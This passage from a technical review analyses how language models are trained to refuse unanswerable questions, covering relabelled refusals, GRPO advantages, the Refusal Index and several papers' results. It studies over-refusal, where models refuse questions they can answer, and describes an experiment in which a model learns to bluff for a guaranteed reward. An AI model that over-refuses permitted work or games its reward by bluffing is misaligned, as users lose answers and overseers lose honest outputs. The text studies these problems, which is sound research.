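|---|---|---|
| Split targets | The same question appears once with an answer and once with a refusal | Researchers keep several results for one question |
| Clashing neighbours | Two nearly identical questions have opposite targets | Luck, or success rates on either side of the threshold |
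| Reversed order | The model refuses an easier question and attempts a harder one | Luck, or a poor sense of difficulty |
| Outdated target | The target is a refusal, but the model has since learned to answer | Training changes the model |

R-Tuning-R can't split the targets for a question because it keeps only one result. Guan and colleagues' procedure nearly always splits them. With 16 attempts at p = 0.7, the chance of at least one success and one failure is 99.7%. Split targets aren't necessarily harmful, since Kadavath and colleagues' predictor learned well from them.

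Similar questions often get contradictory targets when each question gets one attempt. If the model has a 0.7 probability of answering each of two similar questions correctly, their targets differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Labelling each question by the majority of nine attempts reduces this to 18%.

If a model has a 0.8 chance of answering an easier question correctly and a 0.4 chance on a harder one, and attempts each once, there is a 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% chance that it fails the easier question and succeeds on the harder one, which reverses the labels. The labels come out in the right order 48% of the time and are the same 44% of the time. If the majority of nine attempts sets each label instead, the chance of a reversal is about 0.5%.

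If the payoffs are the same for both questions, a reversal is wrong at every attempt threshold. At a threshold of 0.3 the model should attempt both questions, at 0.5 only the easier one, and at 0.9 neither. With payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, attempting only the harder question scores −0.2 on average, while attempting only the easier one scores 0.6. Reversals can also persist after perfect training. A model that refuses with probability 1 − p will refuse the easier question and attempt the harder one 8% of the time, the same rate as in the labels.

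### Measuring conflict between similar questions

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, blame over-refusal on clashing neighbours and outdated targets, which they call static and dynamic conflict. To measure clashes, they record the model's internal state in its last layer for each question, as a list of numbers. They compare these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For each question with a refusal as its target, they find the most similar question that kept its answer. Then

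conflict rate = (refusal questions whose closest match has a similarity above 0.97) / (all refusal questions).

They report considerable conflict for both their models, on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. But the measure doesn't show whether luck was responsible. Two questions with p = 0.55 and p = 0.45 should have opposite targets at a threshold of one half, even if they look alike to the model. The conflict rate also tends to rise with the number of answered questions, because each refusal question then has more chances of a close match.

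Zhu, Ma and colleagues cite a fall in accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57% as evidence of over-refusal, but the two figures measure different things. Both come from *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), in which Cheng, Sun and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from Llama-2-7b-chat and labelled the question "known" only if all ten were right. The 45.05% is the share of test questions with that label, and the 28.57% is the share that the model answered correctly after fine-tuning.

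The untrained model's accuracy was probably higher than 45.05%, since it would sometimes have got some of the other questions right too. When Zhu, Ma and colleagues tested the same model on TriviaQA themselves, it got 54.0% right. The comparison they cite therefore seems to understate how many right answers were lost.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues also measure over-refusal more directly. After fine-tuning, the model refused 43% of the questions labelled "known", or 19.24% of all test questions. This is partly because their labelling rule is so strict. A question is more likely than not to be labelled known only if p is above 0.93, so the labels train the model to refuse many questions that it usually gets right.

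The same labelling rule can produce quite different amounts of over-refusal. Cheng, Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on half of the data and used the other half for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable. This model answered 39.30% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.57% after fine-tuning alone, but its refusals of questions labelled unknown fell from 46.19% of all questions to 38.59%.

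### Over-refusal without single-attempt luck

Zhu, Ma and colleagues reduced the role of luck in their labels. On TriviaQA, they scored each question by the share of ten sampled answers that were correct. On MMLU, they used the probability the model assigned to the correct option, which involves no sampling. They still found over-refusal, so the luck of single attempts can't fully explain it.

Their results suggest two other causes, one of which is fine-tuning itself. LLaMA3-8B answered 66.8% of the TriviaQA test questions correctly before fine-tuning, 55.0% after fine-tuning on ordinary answers with no refusals, and 45.4% after fine-tuning with refusals. More than half of the drop therefore occurred without any refusal targets.

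The other is the balance of the training data. LLaMA3-8B scored below one half on 42,457 of the 87,622 TriviaQA training questions, or 48%, but Zhu, Ma and colleagues trained it on four refusals for every answer. If they split the questions at one half and sampled randomly from each group, refusals had 4.3 times as much weight relative to answers as in the full set. With greedy decoding, a model trained on that mixture would refuse any question it estimated to have more than a 19% chance of belonging to the refusal group. The mixture would therefore cause over-refusal even if every label were correct.

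### Targets that go out of date

A refusal that was right at the start of training can become wrong if the model gets better at the question. Zhu, Ma and colleagues looked for this using what they call rehearsal training. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered correctly and confidently, then scored every question again. Of the 5,175 questions that had scored below one half, 3,571 (69%) now scored higher.

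The 69% can include refusals that are still correct. A rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as an improvement, but the model should still refuse at a threshold of one half. The effect was much smaller on TriviaQA, where 12% of the low-scoring questions improved after rehearsal on 1,000 examples and 23% after 8,000.

Some of the TriviaQA improvements may be luck, because those scores come from ten samples. If a question's success rate is 0.3 and training doesn't change it, the second score will be higher than the first about 40% of the time. Most low-scoring questions must have had success rates near zero, since otherwise luck alone would have produced more than 12%. The MMLU scores don't have this problem, but Zhu, Ma and colleagues don't report how many questions crossed the threshold.

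### What the remedy gained

CRaFT filters the training questions in two ways. It first drops a refusal question if its score rose during rehearsal. It then keeps the answered questions on which the model was most certain and the refusal questions on which it was least certain. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between the ten sampled answers.

To compare methods, Zhu, Ma and colleagues devised the Truthful Helpfulness Score. If the untrained model gets a share c₀ of the questions right and w₀ wrong, the score simplifies to

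score = right − (c₀/w₀) × wrong.

This is a payoff of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −c₀/w₀ for an error. Answering therefore beats refusing only when the probability of being right exceeds c₀/(c₀ + w₀), which is the untrained model's accuracy on the questions it answered. A model that was more accurate before training has to meet a higher threshold, although its errors may be no worse for its users.

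The table gives results for LLaMA3-8B in per cent, except that the last column uses payoffs of 1, 0 and −1. "Correctness only" means fine-tuning on refusals chosen by score, without CRaFT's filters.

| Questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Refused | Their score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | none | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 33.7 |
| MMLU | correctness only | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 20.4 | 42.3 |
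| MMLU | CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
| TriviaQA | none | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 0 | 33.6 |
| TriviaQA | correctness only | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 18.8 | 32.2 |
| TriviaQA | CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 21.5 | 32.6 |

Across two models and four sets of questions, CRaFT beat the correctness-only method on the paper's own score in all eight comparisons, by between 0.5 and 13.6 points. But although it was meant to reduce over-refusal, it gave fewer right answers and more refusals in seven of the eight. With payoffs of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, it did better in six comparisons, by at most 4.8 points, and slightly worse in two. Whether CRaFT is an improvement therefore depends largely on how heavily errors are penalised.

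The two filters didn't help equally on every dataset. On MMLU, the certainty filter alone raised LLaMA3-8B's score from 20.4 to 27.2, and the rehearsal filter alone raised it to 25.0. On TriviaQA, the certainty filter alone lowered the score from 18.8 to 12.8.

CRaFT's certainty filter is likely to leave a question out of the refusals if the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, because the model then counts as highly certain. Outcome relabelling would correctly teach the model to refuse that question.

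In any case, it may be hard to teach a model to refuse questions that it answers confidently but wrongly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from errors that don't. After training on 1,000 refusals for errors that didn't draw on such knowledge, the model refused only 28% of the questions that led to knowledge-related errors. When the researchers trained on knowledge-related errors directly, the model still refused only 33% of new cases. They suggest that the internal states behind these errors are too varied for the model to learn a consistent pattern of refusal.

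*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examines how training on each refusal affects other questions. It again uses ten attempts for open questions and still treats over-refusal as a main problem. It computes each training example's gradient, the direction in which the example would change the model's weights. An example counts for more if its gradient makes the model more likely to refuse unknown questions without also making it more likely to refuse known ones. This addresses the effect of a clash more directly than a similarity score does, but it still relies on the initial labels to identify which questions are known.

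### Moving along the trade-off

A model can refuse more unanswerable questions simply by refusing more of everything. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested for this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 700 were in an archived copy of the game's wiki. The other 300 concerned features that the wiki documented only later, such as copper horse armour. For each question, the model read five passages retrieved from the archive and could also use its own knowledge.

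They compared three models that other researchers had trained to abstain with the general-purpose models those researchers had started from.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Attempted answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | – | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
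| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | – | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

Thakur and colleagues also tested 27 other models, some both with and without written reasoning. They recorded the highest abstention rate on unanswerable questions that any model reached at each rate of attempting answerable ones. The three trained models lay on or near this frontier. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained as often as Abstain-R1 on unanswerable questions but attempted more of the answerable ones (78.7%). Training had moved the models along the trade-off between answering and refusing without improving the trade-off itself.

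Trust-Align 3B did, however, tend to refuse harder questions. It refused 395 of the answerable questions, and the original model it was trained from scored 43.2% on those. The overall average implies that the original model scored about 57% on the other 305. But Trust-Align 3B also refused many questions that the original model could answer.

This experiment does not isolate outcome labels as the cause. Trust-Align was trained to abstain whenever the retrieved passages lacked the answer, even if the model could answer without them. Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved passages, and Thakur and colleagues ran it with its own prompt. That prompt alone raised the original model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 75.7%. Separating the effect of the labels would require training several copies of one model in the same way, with labels based on one attempt, many attempts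 or no attempts.

The trade-off appears with other kinds of training too. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared several ways of fine-tuning models on what they already know, using questions about false premises and invented concepts. The version that refused most often caught the most unanswerable questions but also refused the largest share of answerable ones.

### The Refusal Index

A test for reversals needs to measure whether a model refuses the right questions, separately from how often it refuses. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index for this. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing each question and its probability of error if it has to answer, which measures how well the rankings of the questions by each probability agree. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly, 0 if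 they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose four questions have success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. A model that is more likely to refuse each question than the one before it has an index of 1. If it is more likely to refuse the second question than the third, but the order is otherwise the same, its index is 0.8.

Measuring both probabilities directly would take many samples, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes:

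1. The model goes through the questions and may refuse.
2. It then has to answer the questions it refused.
3. A program counts how many questions fall into each combination of refused or attempted and right or wrong.
4. A statistical model assumes that every question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error, which follow normal distributions with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the refusal score passes a cut-off, and errs when the error score passes another.
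5. The value of ρ that best fits the counts gives the index, as (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

If the model refuses half of all the questions and would get half of all the questions wrong if it had to answer them, the share that is both refused and wrong is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). For example, if it refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 350 of those wrong when it has to answer, that share is 0.35, so ρ is 0.59 and the index is 0.57.

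The index changes little when a model only becomes more cautious. Pan and colleagues gave five models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of refusal. The index varied by 9% of its average value, compared with 22% for a common score that combines accuracy and attempts. One model, Gemma-3-12B, was less stable, at 23%. The index should therefore rise when a model learns to choose its refusals better, but stay roughly the same when the model only moves along the trade-off.

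Across 16 general-purpose models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. The index averaged 0.48 for five models tested on facts from Wikipedia. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers gave those models documents that contradicted one another.

A high index doesn't mean that a model refuses the right amount. Probability matching gives a perfect ranking but scores worse than applying the threshold. Pan and colleagues also warn that the index needs large sets of questions to be stable. A researcher looking specifically for split decisions or clashing neighbours would have to ask the same question repeatedly, or in different words, and compare the refusals.

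### Luck in the test

The two-pass estimate depends partly on luck, because it uses one graded answer per question. Suppose a set of questions has success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a model refuses with probability 1 − p, where p is the question's success rate. Its Refusal Index is 1 by definition, but only a third of the questions will be both refused and wrong, so the formula gives an estimate of 0.48. A model that refuses exactly when p is below one half would have an estimated index of 0.69, although no model could do better at that threshold.

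An estimate of about 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of incoherent refusals unless most success rates are close to 0 or 1, where luck matters less. Pan and colleagues checked their estimates against 100 samples per question. The index had a correlation of 85% with an AUROC based on how often each model refused in those samples. This correlation supports using the index to compare models, but it doesn't show that a perfect model would score 1.

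Many tests of over-refusal have a similar problem. They call a question "known" if the model answered it correctly once before training, and count a later refusal as a mistake. Zhu, Ma and colleagues describe an earlier honesty score that compares responses before and after training in this way. They object that the model's knowledge changes during training, so the test labels can go out of date, just as training targets do.

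The test labels would be unreliable even if the model's knowledge stayed the same. If the model's chance of answering correctly is p = 0.3 and the threshold is one half, it should always refuse, but 30% of such questions will be labelled known because of a lucky success. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that applies the threshold perfectly will appear to wrongly refuse a quarter of the questions labelled known. That figure accurately estimates the share of right answers lost to refusals, even though none of those refusals was a bad decision.

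Researchers can avoid the word "known" by scoring each response with the payoffs that set the attempt threshold. Each attempt's score still depends on luck, but this doesn't bias the comparison between policies, and it averages out over many questions. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 and 10,000 independent questions, the average score would typically be within 0.01 of its expected value.

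## Reinforcement learning: when a relabelled failure is rewarded

Supervised fine-tuning on a refusal written for a failed attempt makes that refusal more probable, however often the model's other attempts succeeded. In reinforcement learning, the same refusal is one of several responses. The algorithm compares its reward with the others' and may make the refusal less probable. So although Guan and colleagues write a refusal after every failure, their procedure doesn't necessarily train the model to refuse each time.

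### How GRPO scores a response

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO, an older algorithm. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead takes the average reward of several responses to the same question. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.

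Every token of a response gets the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends dropping the division by the standard deviation because the division biases the updates. The division never changes the sign of an advantage, so the calculations below leave it out at first.

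Suppose the model attempts the birthplace question eight times and gets seven right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.75, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.25 and the wrong one has −1.75. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

Researchers who train robots have the same problem. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot told to put a green container in a bowl that puts a roll of tape there instead. The method relabels the instruction as "put the tape in the bowl", so the failure becomes a success at a different task. Guan and colleagues also get a learning signal from failures, but they change the response and keep the question the same.

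### How a relabelled refusal compares with its group

Suppose k of the G attempts are right. Guan and colleagues add a refusal with a reward of 0 for each of the G − k failures, which makes 2G − k responses. If each refusal joins the group of the question it came from, the average reward is

(k − (G − k)) / (2G − k) = (2k − G) / (2G − k),

and the advantage of each refusal is 0 minus that average:

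A(refusal) = (G − 2k) / (2G − k).

This is positive only if fewer than half of the attempts were right. The table shows the advantages for groups of eight.

| Right attempts out of 8 | Refusals added | Right answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 6 | +1.29 | +0.29 | −0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 1 | +0.33 | −0.67 | −1.67 |

In the last row, the model failed once in eight attempts, and training makes the refusal written for that failure less likely. R-Tuning-R would have used the same refusal as a training target if the failed attempt had been the only one.

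The payoffs matter here too, unlike in supervised relabelling. If a refusal earns r and an error earns −c, the refusal's advantage is positive when

k/G < (r + c) / (1 + c).

The right-hand side is the attempt threshold, so GRPO compares the share of correct attempts with the right threshold, although it isn't explicitly set up to estimate p.

### The luck that remains

The share of right attempts is still only an estimate of p. If p = 0.6 and the threshold is one half, the model should attempt the question, but about 17% of groups of eight attempts contain fewer than four right answers and so push it towards refusing. The figure is 14% with groups of 16, the size Guan and colleagues use. For the birthplace question, where p = 0.7, it is 6% with eight attempts and 3% with 16, whereas a single attempt gives the wrong label 30% of the time.

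These pushes add up over many groups, so what matters is their average. Bottman and Oblomkov prove a useful result about a model choosing between two kinds of response. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the group's total push towards one kind is the sum of that kind's advantages. For the refusals in Guan and colleagues' procedure, the sum is

(G − k)(G − 2k) / (2G − k).

With eight attempts, its expected value is zero when p is about 0.55. The model learns to refuse below that point and to attempt above it. This point is higher than one half because the procedure adds refusals only to failures. An unlucky group therefore contributes many refusals with positive advantages, while a lucky group contributes only a few, with negative advantages.

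If the researchers paired every attempt with a refusal, whether or not it succeeded, the sum would be (G − 2k)/2, which averages zero at exactly p = 0.5. The outcome bias of this procedure is therefore the gap between 0.50 and 0.55, which is small and shrinks to about 0.02 with 16 attempts. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, a model that refuses at p = 0.55 when it should attempt loses 0.10 points per question.

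This calculation assumes that the model never refuses of its own accord, that all responses have the same length, and that the update is small enough for GRPO's limits on large changes not to apply. Dividing by the standard deviation moves the balance point for groups of eight only slightly, to about 0.56. The most important assumption is that the model can't tell from its reasoning whether an attempt is going well, though in Countdown it often can.

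Researchers on robots and games have studied a related bias for longer. Hindsight experience replay relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever goal it happened to reach. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that this overestimates outcomes that depend on luck, because any action that led to a goal, even by luck, looks like a good way to reach it. The bias disappears when each action always has the same result. *USHER* (2022) corrects it by reweighting the examples and reports higher success rates in a range of environments with random outcomes. Relabelled refusals avoid the worst of this problem because a refusal earns 0 whatever happens, so luck affects only how many of them join the group.

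### A judgement made late

The relabelled refusal comes at the end of the failed reasoning, and in Countdown the model can check its result by then. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, the target is 0.3. DeepSeek-R1 tries several approaches, then gives an expression that equals 0.6 but states that it equals 0.3. In another, Qwen3-8B works out that its expression doesn't equal the target of 151 and submits it as the final answer anyway. Derivations that look sound but contain errors like these make up 57% to 68% of the futile reasoning that Guan and colleagues examined.

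Such failures come from bad judgement, as with the wrong sum that a quick check would expose. Guan and colleagues train the model by comparing submitting the wrong expression with refusing. When all the attempts in a group fail, the same reasoning has an advantage of −0.5 in the original and +0.5 in the edited copy, which ends in a refusal. The two roughly cancel, so the model mainly learns to end that reasoning with a refusal instead of a wrong answer.

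On easier puzzles the comparison works less well. Suppose seven of eight attempts are right and the eighth has plainly gone wrong. Refusing there would earn 0 instead of −1, yet the refusal has an advantage of −0.67 because the group's average is so high. If the model refuses with probability h after reasoning like this, the push towards refusing is

−0.67(1 − h) + 1.67h = 2.33h − 0.67,

which is negative unless h is already above 29%. Ordinary GRPO avoids this error on average because it samples refusals in proportion to h, so subtracting the group average doesn't favour either ending. Inserting refusals by hand upsets that balance. On puzzles that the model usually solves, the procedure may therefore discourage some refusals that would be good judgement.

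A false belief about a birthplace may leave no such sign in the reasoning, so we can't infer from good results on Countdown how well the method would work on trivia.

### What Guan and colleagues found

Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on Countdown puzzles, 1,000 each with four, six and eight numbers. They tested the models on 100 more puzzles of each size and on 100 Sudoku puzzles, with eight responses to each puzzle. In the table, "error share" means errors as a percentage of all responses that weren't right, so a model that never refuses has an error share of 100%.

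| Model | Training | Countdown: right | Countdown: refused | Countdown: error share | Sudoku: right | Sudoku: error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 59.7% | 13.9% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 89.4% |
| 8B | reinforcement, refusals earn −1 | 64.1% | 0.3% | 99.0% | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| 8B | reinforcement, refusals earn 0 | 62.7% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 44.6% | 86.0% |
| 8B | supervised | 59.1% | 35.2% | 17.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
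| 8B | hindsight refusals | 61.0% | 37.2% | 7.0% | 46.3% | 43.0% |
| 14B | none | 63.3% | 7.9% | 78.6% | 50.8% | 80.5% |
| 14B | reinforcement, refusals earn −1 | 56.4% | 2.2% | 95.0% | 43.6% | 83.0% |
| 14B | reinforcement, refusals earn 0 | 68.2% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 48.4% | 79.0% |
| 14B | supervised | 63.1% | 31.3% | 15.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 14B | hindsight refusals | 67.3% | 32.5% | 1.0% | 44.9% | 36.0% |

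The paper also reports a reliability score, which counts a right answer as 1, a refusal as 0.5 and an error as 0. When these values are rescaled to payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the 8-billion-parameter model's average on Countdown rises from 0.33 to 0.58 with hindsight refusals, and the larger model's rises from 0.34 to 0.67. Giving refusals a reward of 0 is enough to bring the larger model to 0.61, and adding the relabelled refusals makes a large difference only for the smaller model.

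This training included no Sudoku, so Sudoku tests whether the models learned something general. The 8-billion-parameter model kept nearly all its accuracy and made about half as many errors. The larger model also halved its errors, from 40% of responses to 20%, but its right answers fell by six percentage points. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, its average still rose from 0.11 to 0.25.

The larger supervised model collapsed on Sudoku just as the smaller one did, so the supervised models' low error shares are not a sign of success. Guan and colleagues conclude that supervised training memorises patterns, while their own method teaches a model the real limits of its ability. But their comparison doesn't show that relabelling caused the supervised models to fail, because it changes several things at once. The supervised models learn from a fixed set of responses at a learning rate 80 times higher,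 while the other models learn from their own current attempts.

Guan and colleagues also tested the trained 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 59.9% to 58.3%, and the reliability score rose from 0.599 to 0.677. These figures imply that the model refused about 19% of the time and that its errors fell from 40% to 23%. If training changed nothing else, fewer than one in ten refusals replaced a correct answer. This is the paper's best evidence that the method doesn't depend on calculations that a model can check.

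### Did the models refuse too much?

Guan and colleagues separate solvable from unsolvable puzzles when they study existing models. With a prompt that encourages refusals, 20% of Qwen3-32B's responses were attempts at unsolvable puzzles and 3.4% were refusals of solvable ones. They don't report the same breakdown for the models they trained, so their results don't directly show how much over-refusal their method caused.

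The accuracy figures still allow a rough check. The 8-billion-parameter model got 64.1% right on Countdown after ordinary reinforcement learning. If the hindsight-trained model had the same skill and refused at random 37.2% of the time, it would have got about 40% right. It got 61.0%, so most of its refusals must have replaced attempts that would have failed.

Dividing refusals by solvability alone would misclassify some sensible ones. If the model usually solves a puzzle but reaches a dead end on one attempt, its refusal would count as over-conservative. A better test would make the model continue from each refusal and give its best answer, then measure how many of those answers are right. If more than half are, the model should have answered.

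Some of the paper's refusal figures also conflict. According to the text, untrained models never refuse at any difficulty, but the main table lists refusal rates of 13.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.9% for the larger one. On Sudoku, the table lists a refusal rate of 10.6% for the untrained smaller model, but that model's accuracy and reliability score imply 5.6%.

The first conflict affects Guan and colleagues' argument that refusals are too rare for reinforcement learning to work. If the smaller model refuses 13.9% of the time, a group of 16 would contain about two refusals on average. The larger model started with fewer refusals, yet it learned to refuse from the reward alone. So a shortage of refusals may not fully explain why the smaller model failed to learn.

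### When refusing spreads to easy questions

Reinforcement learning can cause severe over-refusal without relabelling. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model began each reply with a token that meant either "answer" or "refuse". They tested it on 500 easy questions that weren't in the training set.

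Within ten updates, the median probability of answering these easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. The model could still answer them, and was right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to reply. When Che and colleagues repeated the training with the reward signal from the hard questions switched off, the median stayed at 1.000, so refusing had spread from the hard questions to the easy ones.

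Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should prevent this. But Che and colleagues prove that, in the kind of model they analyse, the effects of the penalty and the reward both fade as the probability of answering approaches zero, so almost nothing makes a model that has stopped answering start again. A 7-billion-parameter model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 updates.

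Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar collapse on grade-school mathematics. When the penalty for errors was four times the break-even level, their model refused at least 99% of the test problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. When the penalty was only a quarter above break-even, the model was more selective, refusing 11% of the problems it had previously solved in five or fewer of eight attempts and 1% of the rest.

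In these collapses, the model changes its general willingness to answer faster than it learns which questions to answer. Luck on single attempts doesn't explain them, because a problem solved eight times out of eight has no failures to relabel.

Attempting all of Guan and colleagues' puzzles earns more than refusing all of them, so the puzzles don't meet one of the conditions for the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. A harder training set or a larger penalty for errors could change that.

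Dividing by the standard deviation also matters more when the penalty is larger. Suppose seven of eight responses are refusals with a reward of 0 and one is an attempt. After the division, the attempt's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty's size. Che and colleagues show that a model that seldom answers is therefore trained as if the penalty were 1, whatever value the researchers chose. If they chose 3, the attempt threshold drops from 3/4 to 1/2. Guan and colleagues' penalty is already 1, so their threshold stays at 1/2.

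### A checker and a lottery

Bottman and Oblomkov ran an experiment in which a program rewarded attempts at random, with the right average reward but no regard for whether the attempts were correct. Grading normally provides both a certain expected reward and information about which attempts are good, and this experiment separates the two. It doesn't involve relabelled refusals.

The main task uses small logic puzzles in which the model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a given conclusion follows. If it says the conclusion follows, it receives a reward of b = 0.6, even without a valid proof. If it says the conclusion doesn't follow, it must list every conclusion that does, and it receives r only if a program accepts the list. On puzzles where the conclusion doesn't follow, the model can therefore bluff and receive 0.6 for certain, or answer honestly and receive r with probability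 p. The certain reward has the same role here as a refusal has elsewhere.

An attempt has a higher expected reward than the bluff when pr > b, or equivalently when pr/b is above 1. Before training, p was 0.77 for the main model, a version of Qwen2.5-3B. In one condition r was 0.737, so the expected reward for an attempt was 0.57, slightly less than for the bluff (pr/b = 0.95).

Bottman and Oblomkov trained some copies with the checking program and others with a lottery that gave r to a random 77% of honest attempts, whether or not the list was correct. Both rewards therefore had the same expected value at the start. The table shows how often each trained model was honest on new puzzles whose conclusion doesn't follow. The harder puzzles need longer proofs, and p was 0.66 for the model trained on them.

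| Puzzles | pr/b | Runs (checker, lottery) | Honest with checker | Honest with lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.80 | 3, 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Easier | 0.93 | 2, 1 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| Easier | 0.95 | 4, 4 | 68–85% | 0–1% |
| Easier | 1.07 | 2, 1 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| Easier | 3.00 | 1, 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Harder | 0.92 | 3, 3 | 20–47% | 0–0.2% |

When attempts were rewarded more than bluffing, the model stayed honest even under the lottery, because the random rewards averaged above 0.6 over thousands of attempts. When attempts were rewarded slightly less, every lottery run collapsed into bluffing, as the expected rewards predict. In both cases the model learned from the average reward rather than from individual draws.

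The checker made a difference just below the threshold. At 0.95, all four checked runs first became much less honest, then recovered. Over the same period, the model's success rate on fresh puzzles rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. By then an attempt was worth 0.64, more than the bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which attempts have to improve before the model stops making them.

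They also checked whether the model had merely learned to attempt easier puzzles. By the end, its attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and choosing easier puzzles explained only about one of those points. In the two lottery conditions where attempts remained common throughout, the success rate started and ended at 0.77. A lottery rewards bad attempts as often as good ones, so it doesn't train the model to make better ones.

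There were few runs, particularly at ratios other than 0.95. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checked runs ended honest, two were in between and two collapsed, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. If the type of reward made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large in the number of honest runs would be 0.015. Before the runs on the harder puzzles finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of ending honest and that every lottery run would collapse. The results agreed with this prediction.

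For relabelled refusals, the experiment suggests that chance in the results matters less than whether the results also depend on the quality of the attempt. A real grade is partly luck, but training can use the part that reflects quality. However, the experiment can't isolate the luck of a single attempt. The lottery used one average success rate for every puzzle, so it also removed the difference between puzzles the model usually solves and puzzles it usually fails. A closer test would reward each attempt at random, with the probability set by the model's success rate on that puzzle. Bottman and Oblomkov also didn't run a lottery for "I don't know".

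The race also gives a reason not to encourage refusals too early. A model that stops attempting a type of question stops getting better at it, so refusing questions it can't yet answer can keep it from learning to answer them. On the harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded the model only for valid proofs and lists, then switched to the rewards that gave 20–47% honesty in the table. All three runs ended between 78% and 82% honest. Guan and colleagues' models are at less risk because they still work through a puzzle before refusing it, and so keep practising.

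## Labels based on predicted success

Researchers need an estimate of p that doesn't depend on a single attempt, so that luck doesn't decide a question's label. They have estimated p from repeated attempts, agreement between sampled answers, the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, and probes of its internal state.

| Estimate | Work per training question | Needs an answer key? | Main weakness |
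|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | about ten graded answers | yes, for every question | cost |
| Agreement | about ten answers, sorted by meaning | only to choose a cut-off | a wrong answer that the model always repeats |
| Confidence | one answer | only to choose a cut-off | a wrong answer with a high probability |
| Probe | one reading of the question | yes, for a separate set of questions | questions unlike those in that set |

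### Success rates and a chosen cut-off

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled ten answers from LLaMA2-Chat-13B to each of 8,000 trivia questions and compared several ways of turning them into training targets. One version uses a refusal as the target only if all ten answers are wrong, and otherwise uses one of the correct answers. Another makes every answer a separate example and replaces each wrong one with a refusal. This second version is outcome relabelling with ten results per question, and it makes the training set ten times as large.

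They measured two kinds of refusal. "Prudence" is the share of refusals among questions that the model didn't get right before training and still doesn't. "Over-conservativeness" is the share of refusals among questions that it got right before training.

| Training targets | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| a refusal only if all ten attempts fail | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
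| a refusal for each failed attempt | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |
| an answer with a stated level of confidence | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |

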